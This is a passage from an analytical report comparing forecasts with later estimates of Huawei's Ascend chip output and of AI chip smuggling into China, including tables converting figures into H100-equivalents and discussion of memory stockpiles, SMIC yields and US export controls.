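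The boldest claim comes from Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. If they were Ascend 910Cs, the cluster would equal about 38,500 H100e. At a quarter of their peak speed, the chips could repeat the pre-training of K2, another trillion-parameter model, in under four days. The parameter count therefore doesn't show that Meituan kept 50,000 chips working together for long. The number of training tokens and the length of the run would show whether it did. If so, the run would be strong evidence that China can train large models without Nvidia.

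DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950-generation Ascend chips. If they are all 950DTs, they amount to about 81,000 H100e, roughly the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in August 2026. In theory, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two months, again at a quarter of peak speed.

In notes of a conversation with investors that circulated widely in China in 2026, Liang Wenfeng says he would like to spend DeepSeek's money within half a year if possible. 虎嗅网 takes the money to mean DeepSeek's first outside funding of about 50 billion yuan, or $7 billion. Nobody has publicly authenticated the notes, and a founder who is raising money has good reason to sound ambitious. Even if the notes are accurate and all the money went on compute, DeepSeek would be spending about $3.5 billion a quarter, roughly a third of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026.

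## How did forecasts of Huawei's chip output fare?

Huawei probably made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times the maximum that a senior US official had forecast to Congress that June. Several other forecasts were also too low, mainly because Huawei had stockpiled so many foreign parts. Analysts were much more accurate about Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, correctly expecting it to produce only a few percent as much compute. Nvidia produced so much more that even a fourfold underestimate of Huawei's output made little difference to the comparison.

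### Dies, chips and sales

The older Ascend 910B has one compute die, while the 910C has two of the same kind. A million dies can therefore become a million 910Bs or 500,000 910Cs, with the same total compute. If a 910C counts as 0.77 H100e, a 910B counts as about 0.385.

The most detailed account of Huawei's plans is *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News that relies on unnamed people. They expected about 300,000 910Cs in 2025 and up to a million dies for the whole Ascend line. Those 910Cs would use 600,000 dies, and the other 400,000 could become 910Bs. The same plan could therefore be reported as 300,000 910Cs, 700,000 chips or a million dies. The million included dies already in Huawei's inventory, so some may have been made in earlier years.

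Huawei's chip output also differs from its sales. The company had told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, and it reserved about another 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. Counting only sales would have missed about a third of the 910Cs.

### The forecasts for 2025

The lowest forecast came from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. On June 12, 2025, he told a congressional hearing that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*; see also Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). He seems to have been forecasting everything Huawei would deliver, since he added that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China,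 though "capacity" could conceivably have meant only what SMIC was able to make. He also warned Congress against a false sense of security, because China was catching up quickly.

Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho, had been much closer. Soon after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, he forecast 700,000 Ascend chips for the year, counting the 910A, 910B and 910C together. The Chinese technology news site TechNode reported his figure second-hand.

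*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, September 2025) forecast output of 805,000 chips, 653,000 of them 910Cs. It called the reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) used a median scenario of 400,000 910Cs and a deliberately aggressive one of 800,000 in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He described the latter as double the highest public estimate, although Mizuho and SemiAnalysis had both already published figures of about 800,000. McGuire credited SemiAnalysis with an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but in the firm's September report a number like that appears only for 2026.

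Epoch AI later put the outcome at 800,000 units. With the mix of chips that Patel and his colleagues expected, that comes to about 560,000 H100e:

(653,000 × 0.77) + (152,000 × 0.385) ≈ 561,000

| Forecast for 2025 | Chips | H100e | Estimated outcome as a multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June | at most 200,000 | 154,000 if all were 910Cs | 4 in chips, 3.6 in compute |
| Mizuho, spring | 700,000 | mix not stated | 1.1 in chips |
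| Huawei's plans in Gulf News, September | 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies in all | up to 385,000 | 2.2 in 910Cs, 1.5 in compute |
| Patel and colleagues, September | 805,000 | 561,000 | 1 |
| McGuire, median case, December | 400,000 | 308,000 | 2 in chips, 1.8 in compute |
| McGuire, aggressive case, December | 800,000 | 616,000 | 1 in chips, 0.9 in compute |

Mizuho deserves the most credit because it made its forecast with most of the year still to go. By September, and certainly by December, the other forecasters were largely estimating past output.

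Only the big misses in the table are reliable, since Huawei publishes no production count. Epoch AI's figure is almost identical to SemiAnalysis's, but it relies on some of SemiAnalysis's memory data, so the two may not be independent. If Huawei actually made 600,000 chips, Mizuho's forecast was 17 percent too high instead of slightly too low, and Kessler's was still wrong by a factor of three.

Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 910C supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The standard version links 384 chips, so these systems contain at least 384,000 910Cs if all the supernodes are full-sized. The 2025 total remains uncertain because some of those chips date from 2026 and many other 910Cs presumably went into ordinary servers, but Huawei's claim makes a total as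 low as 200,000 hard to believe.

An early figure for Huawei's 2024 output was also lower than a later count. Blablová and Rahman cited a report that Huawei had made 200,000 910Bs that year, but Patel and colleagues later counted 507,000 Ascend chips, most of them 910Bs.

### TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory

Huawei had obtained large quantities of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad, so a forecast based on what Chinese factories could make was bound to be too low.

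The dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. US rules barred TSMC from making them for Huawei, but Huawei ordered them through another company, Sophgo. Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company and puts the 2024 purchases at roughly $500 million. Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way, by Patel and colleagues' count.

Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies was enough for every Ascend chip it made in 2024 and 2025. By SemiAnalysis's figures, those chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. If a fifth of the dies were wasted during packaging, Huawei needed 2.5 to 2.8 million. It probably used some dies from SMIC as well, since Patel and his colleagues expected the TSMC stockpile to last until about the middle of 2026. But Huawei could have reached 800,000 chips in 2025 without SMIC's dies if nearly all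 the TSMC dies worked.

The memory came mostly from Samsung. BIS announced its controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China between those dates, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel's team blames US officials and the press for signalling the restrictions months in advance.

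Huawei ran short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before it ran short of dies. Patel's team estimated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascend chips in 2025 with enough HBM for all its dies. During trade talks that year, China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines, the tools that print circuits on silicon.

### What SMIC contributed

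SMIC's 7-nanometre production refuted Rasser and Wolf's 2022 forecast that Chinese chipmaking would degrade, and Allen's description of the controls as a death sentence. SMIC's factories survived partly on stockpiled equipment and partly because the rules still allowed them usable machines. SMIC prints its chips with older lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light. It exposes each layer several times to draw finer lines than one pass allows, though this takes longer and causes more defects. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that most Chinese buyers could still legally buy one such machine, ASML's NXT:1980.

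Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or finer by the end of 2025. Estimates of SMIC's yield, the proportion of dies that work, are much less settled. IFP cites reports of 5 to 20 percent for Ascend dies, compared with a likely 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwell. Mizuho estimated about 30 percent for Huawei's Ascend 910C.

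Nobody has shown how many of the 2025 chips contained SMIC dies. As of October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory. IFP thought China might not yet have made Ascend chips in volume. But teardowns cover only a few chips, and Huawei would naturally have used up its TSMC dies first.

The Ascend 950, which went into mass production in early 2026, is a better test, because Epoch AI expects most of its dies to come from SMIC. Huawei designed it with two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for the 910C's. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. Suppose 70 percent of SMIC's phone chips work, an assumption that Epoch AI uses as an illustration. Those chips measure 137 square millimetres, and with the same density of defects the yield of a die of area *A* is

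0.7^(*A*/137)

This gives yields of 18 percent for the 910C's dies and 35 percent for the 950's. More of the 950's smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many good dies per wafer.

SMIC would have enough capacity to make Huawei's AI chips even at a poor yield. Epoch AI expects about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would require around 2.7 million good dies after allowing for packaging losses. A wafer has room for roughly 140 dies of this size, so at a 35 percent yield SMIC would have to process about 4,600 wafers a month, a tenth of its estimated capacity. At a 10 percent yield, it would need about a third. That supports SemiAnalysis's view that memory was the tighter limit, although SMIC also needs that capacity for phone chips and for Huawei's Chinese rivals.

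### Output that depended on stockpiles

A stockpile can make a company's output look much more sustainable than it is. Suppose a factory receives enough parts for 200,000 chips a year and has parts for another million in a warehouse. It can make 700,000 chips a year for two years, but output then falls to 200,000 a year unless its regular supply has grown.

IFP cites a SemiAnalysis projection that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, would produce only 40,000 stacks of HBM in 2025, enough for 5,000 910Cs. Practically all of Huawei's 800,000 chips that year therefore depended on foreign memory. Kessler's figure of 200,000 would have been far too high as a forecast of how many Ascends China could make entirely from its own parts.

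Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million stacks of foreign memory left at the end of 2025, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. It assumes that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. The chips Huawei produced in late 2024 and 2025 contained about 6.1 million stacks, with eight in each of 610,000 910Cs and four in each of 300,000 910Bs. Epoch AI also assumes that a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, which raises the number of stacks used to 7.6 million. HBM smuggled during 2025 may have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs, but Epoch AI infers this from unusually high revenues at two of Samsung's distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative.

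Those leftovers are part of its estimate for 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e each | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.77 | 331,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
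| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | 871,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, probably because it credits the 910C with slightly more speed.

If the mix is right, chips with Chinese memory make up 57 percent of the compute in 2026, up from almost nothing a year earlier. But most of them are 950PRs, for which Huawei gave up HBM. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second to and from its memory, half as much as the 910C. Huawei intends it for the first stage of answering a question, when a model reads the user's text, which takes a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. Huawei reserves the scarcer 950DT for writing the answer, which requires the chip to read the model's parameters from memory again and again. Huawei can now keep making chips without foreign HBM, but many of them are less versatile.

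### Huawei's share of Nvidia's output

McGuire's main forecast was about Huawei's compute relative to Nvidia's. On his aggressive assumptions, it would be about 5 percent in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 give

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, 1.5 million against 5.9 million, and its average chip has about 15 percent of the computing power, 0.59 H100e against 3.9. The combined computing power of Huawei's chips is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, it reaches only 6 percent.

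The 2025 forecast was also accurate enough to judge whether Huawei could replace Nvidia, although it was far below Huawei's true output. IFP puts Nvidia's output that year at 2.31 million B300-equivalents and converts SemiAnalysis's estimate for Huawei into 146,000, or 6 percent of Nvidia's total. Kessler's forecast of 200,000 chips converts to 40,000, or just under 2 percent, and either share is too small for Huawei to have replaced Nvidia.

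McGuire was partly lucky, because his errors about Huawei and Nvidia cancel out when calculating Huawei's share. His aggressive case for 2026, which he presented as an exaggeration, assumed 2 million Huawei chips, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, or about 1.27 million H100e. A 4 percent share then implies about 32 million H100e for Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimates for both companies are around 30 percent lower. His median case, in which Huawei's share was under 3 percent, fits the 2025 estimates less well than the aggressive case.

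He was also right that the 950 would be slower than the 910C, at least in arithmetic, as Huawei's published plans showed. Unit counts don't reflect this difference. Epoch AI estimates that the number of Ascends nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, but their compute grew by only about 57 percent.

These shares probably overstate Huawei's position, since they use theoretical speeds. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that a 910C delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance in practice, compared with 77 percent on paper. Comparing memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed would favour Huawei more. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 advantage over chips that use Chinese HBM at nearly 200 times in arithmetic but only 71 times in memory bandwidth.

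### The dispute over 2026

Forecasters disagree about 2026 much more than they did about 2025. In October 2025 IFP gave Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents for the following year. To compare this with Epoch AI's figure, it has to be in H100e. IFP estimates total US output in 2025 as both 3.67 million B300-equivalents and 13.9 million H100-equivalents, so its conversion factor is

13.9 ÷ 3.67 ≈ 3.79

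Huawei's range then becomes 235,000 to 606,000 H100e.

Converting IFP's B300-equivalents to H100e takes a factor of 3.79, because IFP built its unit from the score that US export rules use, which gives the B300 credit for its very fast 4-bit arithmetic. The B300's 8-bit speed suggests a factor of only about 2.5. A 910C is worth 0.2 B300-equivalents, which is 0.76 H100e with the first factor, close to the usual figure, and 0.5 with the second. The choice between 4-bit and 8-bit speeds matters even more for comparisons between countries. In IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), it changes the projected American lead in compute made in 2026 from 21 times to 49 times, assuming no exports or smuggling.

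IFP's later estimate is at the low end of its range. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) says that a million Nvidia H200s would give China about four times as much compute as it could manufacture that year. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this implies about 250,000 H100e for all Chinese designers combined.

| Estimate for 2026 | What it covers | H100e |
|---|---|---|
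| Patel and colleagues, converted from IFP's unit | Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 235,000 |
| IFP, March 2026 | All chips that China can manufacture | about 250,000 |
| Huawei's plans in Gulf News, converted from IFP's unit | Huawei, including dies in inventory | 606,000 |
| McGuire, median and aggressive cases | Huawei | 640,000 and 1.27 million |
| Epoch AI | Huawei, with all sources of memory | 880,000 |

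Most of the disagreement is about memory. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, so Huawei's output would fall. They considered slower kinds of memory but judged them unsuitable for leading language models and for serving users on a large scale. Huawei used slower memory anyway in the 950PR, which now accounts for half the chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

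Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone could support 121,000 H100e. It assumes that CXMT reaches its planned capacity only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate by three quarters. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* guesses much higher, that Chinese companies could produce enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100.

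IFP's figure of 250,000 H100e is probably too low. Even if "manufacture" excludes chips that contain foreign memory, the comparable part of Epoch AI's estimate is 500,000 H100e, twice as much. Huawei would pass IFP's figure with 500,000 950PR chips, two-thirds of its reported target. TechNode reports that by September 2026 Huawei said its 950-series supernodes were in commercial use.

Epoch AI's figure could easily be too high, though. Its count of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report about what Huawei planned to ship. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but that may reflect the same plan. The 950DT was not due until the last quarter, and SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend, so Huawei has little room to recover from a delay. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes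 "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up".

Huawei's expected revenue also suggests that 1.5 million chips may be too many. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* refers to dollars, which would be $8,000 a chip if Huawei sold 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, and at that price $12 billion would buy only 600,000 chips. The revenue figure is compatible with 1.5 million chips only if the 950PR is much cheaper or Huawei keeps a large share of its chips for its own cloud business, as it did in 2025.

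SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei's compute would fall in 2026. That would be correct only if the true figure were more than a third below Epoch AI's estimate. This is possible, but Huawei would have to miss its 950PR target badly or have had much less foreign memory left than Epoch AI thinks. The two forecasts differ over whether Huawei's compute is closer to 1 percent or 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100e.

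## How did forecasts of chip smuggling fare?

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand controlled AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In 2023, researchers correctly expected smuggling to grow, but their central estimate for 2025 was 5,500 chips, perhaps a fiftieth of the true number. Their range was so wide that the outcome may fall inside it. The true number is uncertain because later estimates of it depend heavily on a guess about the share of smuggling that investigators find.

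### The forecast of October 2023

Grunewald and Aird (2023) made the original forecast in *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald published a shorter version for CNAS later the same month.

Both papers forecast that only hundreds of controlled chips would reach China in 2023, though Fist and Grunewald's CNAS paper called the low thousands plausible. Grunewald and Aird gave a 95 percent interval of 25 to 5,000. They estimated that people with links to the Chinese state could smuggle 5,500 chips in 2025 if the smugglers aimed for large quantities and the United States took no new countermeasures. Their 95 percent interval for that estimate was 150 to 200,000, with about a 20 percent chance of more than 25,000. Fist and Grunewald gave a looser estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

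These numbers came partly from simulations that drew repeatedly from ranges of plausible values, as Epoch AI does for its intervals. The simulations covered two kinds of smuggling. In the first, many shell companies place small orders. The central estimate for this scenario was 1,500 chips in 2025, with an interval of 10 to 190,000. In the second, a few real cloud companies buy in bulk and send much of the hardware to China. The central estimate there was 14,000 chips, with an interval of 900 to 210,000.

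Grunewald and Aird chose a figure between the two, partly because they felt that large-scale smuggling is "harder in practice than it seems from afar". Fist and Grunewald wrote that the simulations mainly indicated that large-scale smuggling was at least plausible.

### Later estimates

The later estimates for 2024 and 2025 are far higher than the forecast. None of them covers 2023, so nobody can properly score the forecast for that year. The table counts chips, as the 2023 papers did, and takes the later estimates from Epoch AI's comparison.

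| Year | Forecast of October 2023 (95% interval) | Later estimates (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hundreds (25–5,000) | None |
| 2024 | Thousands to tens of thousands | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000); Epoch AI: 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | 5,500 (150–200,000) | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000); Epoch AI: 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

Fist and Grunewald produced the estimate that first contradicted their own forecast. It appeared in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), rounded to 140,000 chips. They kept the two scenarios from 2023 but had much better evidence, because six news outlets had by then reported large-scale smuggling. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the listing data patchy and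 probably unreliable. Several sellers could have advertised the same chips, or chips they hoped to obtain.

Estimates of how much smuggling added to Chinese computing capacity are just as imprecise. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reports Grunewald's estimate that they made up 10 to 50 percent of China's training capacity that year.

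Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree about how many chips were smuggled and which types they were. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers moved 216,000 chips in 2025, equal to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips, equal to 480,000 H100e, with more compute per chip because it thinks more of them were Blackwells. Over the two years, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 466,000 chips, equal to 660,000 H100e, or about a third of China's total compute.

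These estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for estimating sales inside China. Only Epoch AI's work on individual smuggling cases adds much separate evidence.

### From known cases to a total

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore makes two estimates. It uses court cases and press investigations to estimate how many chips were diverted, and reporting on China's grey market to estimate how many were resold.

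The known diversion cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly 90 percent of that. In the larger case, a US indictment unsealed in March 2026 accuses three people connected to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to ship $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) notes that the indictment does not name the company. Prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but Epoch AI thinks other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

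The second case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, in storage or somewhere else, so Epoch AI assumes that between zero and 50,000 reached China.

A rough version of Epoch AI's calculation uses the middle of each range. Three-quarters of the chips in the Super Micro case, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the chips in the smaller cases come to about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI takes off about a fifth for false or exaggerated reports, which leaves 153,000. It then divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found:

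153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

A detection rate of 10 percent would give an estimate of 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 percent would give 190,000. This range is nearly the same as Epoch AI's full interval for diversion, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000. Uncertainty about the detection rate therefore matters much more than uncertainty about the cases themselves.

Epoch AI bases its central detection rate of 25 percent partly on the rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). It argues that chip smuggling should be detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. The approach is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how much chip smuggling is detected. Epoch also applies the same rate to schemes of every size. If investigators find billion-dollar schemes more easily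 than small ones, dividing the two biggest cases by 25 percent makes the total too high.

Open records alone reveal very little smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese institutions' purchasing records from July 2025 to January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments in trade data from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or half a percent of the value in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents, and it thinks the true volume is almost certainly larger.

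Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each sells. Its ranges for 2024 are 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to 146,000. The full model gives a higher figure because a few very large sellers can pull up the average. Its estimate for both years together is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

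Epoch AI averages the two estimates, with more weight on the diversion estimate, to get its final interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is narrower than either interval alone because a high result from one model is often averaged with a low result from the other. The narrowing would be fully justified only if the two models' errors were independent. But the models share some evidence, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may also appear in the Super Micro indictment.

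### What the trade data add

Customs records offer a way to check smuggling estimates without assuming a detection rate. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

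If the missing $3.2 billion consisted entirely of AI servers, and they cost as much per unit of compute as those in the Super Micro case, they would contain about 180,000 H100e, well within Epoch AI's total. The gap is good evidence that many servers took a route missing from Malaysia's export records, but it doesn't show which chips they contained. Adding it to the known cases could also count some chips twice, because Megaspeed's missing chips had gone to Malaysia too.

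Three months later, SemiAnalysis published a much larger figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The firm compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number reported by data centres outside China, and consistently finds fewer in the data centres. Some of the difference could be chips in warehouses or unreported data centres.

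A capacity of 1.5 gigawatts would support roughly 1.3 million H100e at the density of OpenAI's Abilene site (about 860 H100e per megawatt), or fewer if many of the chips were older and less efficient. The 1.3 million figure is twice Epoch AI's central estimate but within its interval. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, so both estimates could be right if smuggling continued on a large scale in 2026.

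The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence comes from trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped. A Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures for imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China. The mismatch shows that servers travelled indirectly, but it doesn't show that they were AI servers, because ordinary servers, which are legal, have the same customs code.

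The prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. In one smuggling case that CNAS describes, a Chinese buyer ordered 2,400 H100s in servers for $120 million, or $400,000 per eight-chip server. An average that high suggests that AI servers made up most of the value.

Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at no less than about $11 billion in 2026. At the prices in the Super Micro case, that would buy 620,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch AI's estimate for the previous two years combined. The true amount of compute could be lower if the customs values include a black-market markup. Customs data also don't distinguish illegal shipments from any that had a US licence, so some of these AI servers may have reached China legally.

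Rising shipments to Southeast Asia are even weaker evidence of smuggling. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Malaysia was also building data centres, so many of the chips may have stayed there.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has maintained that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", but Tom's Hardware contrasted this claim with China's healthy black market. The claim no longer holds as a general statement. Besides the Super Micro indictment, Epoch AI's cases include a plea deal that indicates 1,776 H100-class chips reached China.

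In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Financial Times broke the story a week after new US licensing rules took effect, and Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) carries Reuters' account of it. Nanos and colleagues take the halt as a sign that Nvidia knows the shipments are risky. But a company that knew of no smuggling might also stop deliveries while it worked out how to comply. It was unclear whether the halt would last, and Nvidia did not immediately comment.

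Nvidia's board has also formed a committee of independent directors to oversee trade compliance and national security risks, according to a statement quoted in *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang* (Tsai, 2026). *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls. Tsai found conflicting reports about whether Nvidia had violated any restrictions. Customers can divert chips without Nvidia breaking the law, so clearing Nvidia would not lower the estimates of smuggled chips.

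### Direction, central estimate and range

Grunewald, Aird and Fist correctly expected more organised smuggling as Chinese demand grew. The cases since then involve far larger quantities than the few chips that traders were selling in 2023. Grunewald and Aird also named Malaysia and Singapore among ten places that smugglers were likely to use. In the two biggest known cases, companies outside China allegedly bought huge numbers of servers, which resembles their bulk-buying scenario much more than many small orders.

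Their central estimate for 2025 was far too low. Epoch AI's estimate is about 50 times higher, and even the bottom of its interval is 20 times higher. CNAS's looser forecast of thousands to tens of thousands a year did somewhat better, since its upper end reaches into Epoch AI's interval for 2024, which starts at 66,000. But it falls below both Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's intervals for 2025, which start above 100,000.

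The range is harder to judge. ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's central estimates for 2025 are both above Grunewald and Aird's upper limit of 200,000 chips, but both estimates' intervals extend below it, so the true number may have been within the range, though if so it was close to the top. Grunewald and Aird gave only a 20 percent chance that more than 25,000 chips would be smuggled, which almost certainly happened. The broadest version of the forecast, hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, contains every later central estimate, but it is so wide that almost any outcome would have fit.

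The 2025 forecast was conditional on a concerted smuggling effort with links to the Chinese state. Much of the evidence concerns commercial traders, and nobody has shown that they were part of such an effort. But if there was no such effort, fewer chips than forecast should have reached China, so an unmet condition wouldn't explain the forecast's error.

### Why the central estimate was too low

CNAS expected the AI chip market to grow about 30 percent a year, or 1.7-fold in two years. The computing capacity added worldwide has instead grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or sixfold in two years. Faster growth gave smugglers more to divert, and newer chips made each successful shipment more valuable.

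But this explains little of the error in the number of chips, which came mainly from underestimating the share that smugglers could get. Grunewald and Aird calculated that their upper limit of 200,000 was about 4 percent of the controlled chips they expected manufacturers to produce in 2025, which implies 5 million chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so 5 million was probably not far too low for 2025, unless output has fallen since. Grunewald and Aird's central estimate was only 0.1 percent of 5 million, whereas 280,000 chips would be nearly 6 percent.

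Grunewald and Aird also wrote just before the October 2023 rule stopped sales of the A800 and H800, which widened the gap between what Chinese buyers wanted and what they could legally buy. Grunewald and Aird had listed a shortage of legal chips among the possible causes of more smuggling, so their reasoning was sound, but their central estimate was much too low.

The H20 ban of April 2025 increased demand again. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China over the next three months. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, which is 9 percent of its estimate for 2025. The true effect was probably larger, since the Financial Times can't have found all the smuggling. But the ban can't be the main reason the forecast failed, because Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, before the ban, is 30 times the forecast for 2025.

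Weak enforcement is also a poor excuse for the forecasts' errors, because the forecasters had assumed it. Fist and Grunewald expected BIS to keep roughly its existing budget. CNAS later found that BIS's budget for export enforcement had fallen over time, adjusted for inflation. It also found that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, compared with that budget's $55 million a year.

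The forecasters also underestimated what smuggling would cost Chinese buyers. Smuggling reduced the compute a buyer got per dollar by only 3 percent in the bulk-buying scenario and by 20 percent in the scenario with many small orders. Grunewald and Aird assumed in both scenarios that smugglers would just break even, although they recognised that smugglers might charge far more. Epoch AI finds that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge. At those prices, a buyer gets a third to a half less compute than the same money would buy legally elsewhere. This increase in cost is still far below the tenfold increase that Heim thought an effective rule might need.

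## Were those who said the controls would fail or backfire right?

Critics of the controls were right that the first rules would let chips through and that Huawei would win customers from Nvidia. But Huawei's sales to those customers haven't yet come close to replacing the compute China lost to the controls. Some critics thought the controls were failing because they were too loose and wanted Washington to tighten them, while others thought they were backfiring by building up Huawei and wanted Washington to relax them.

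### The backfire argument and Allen's reply

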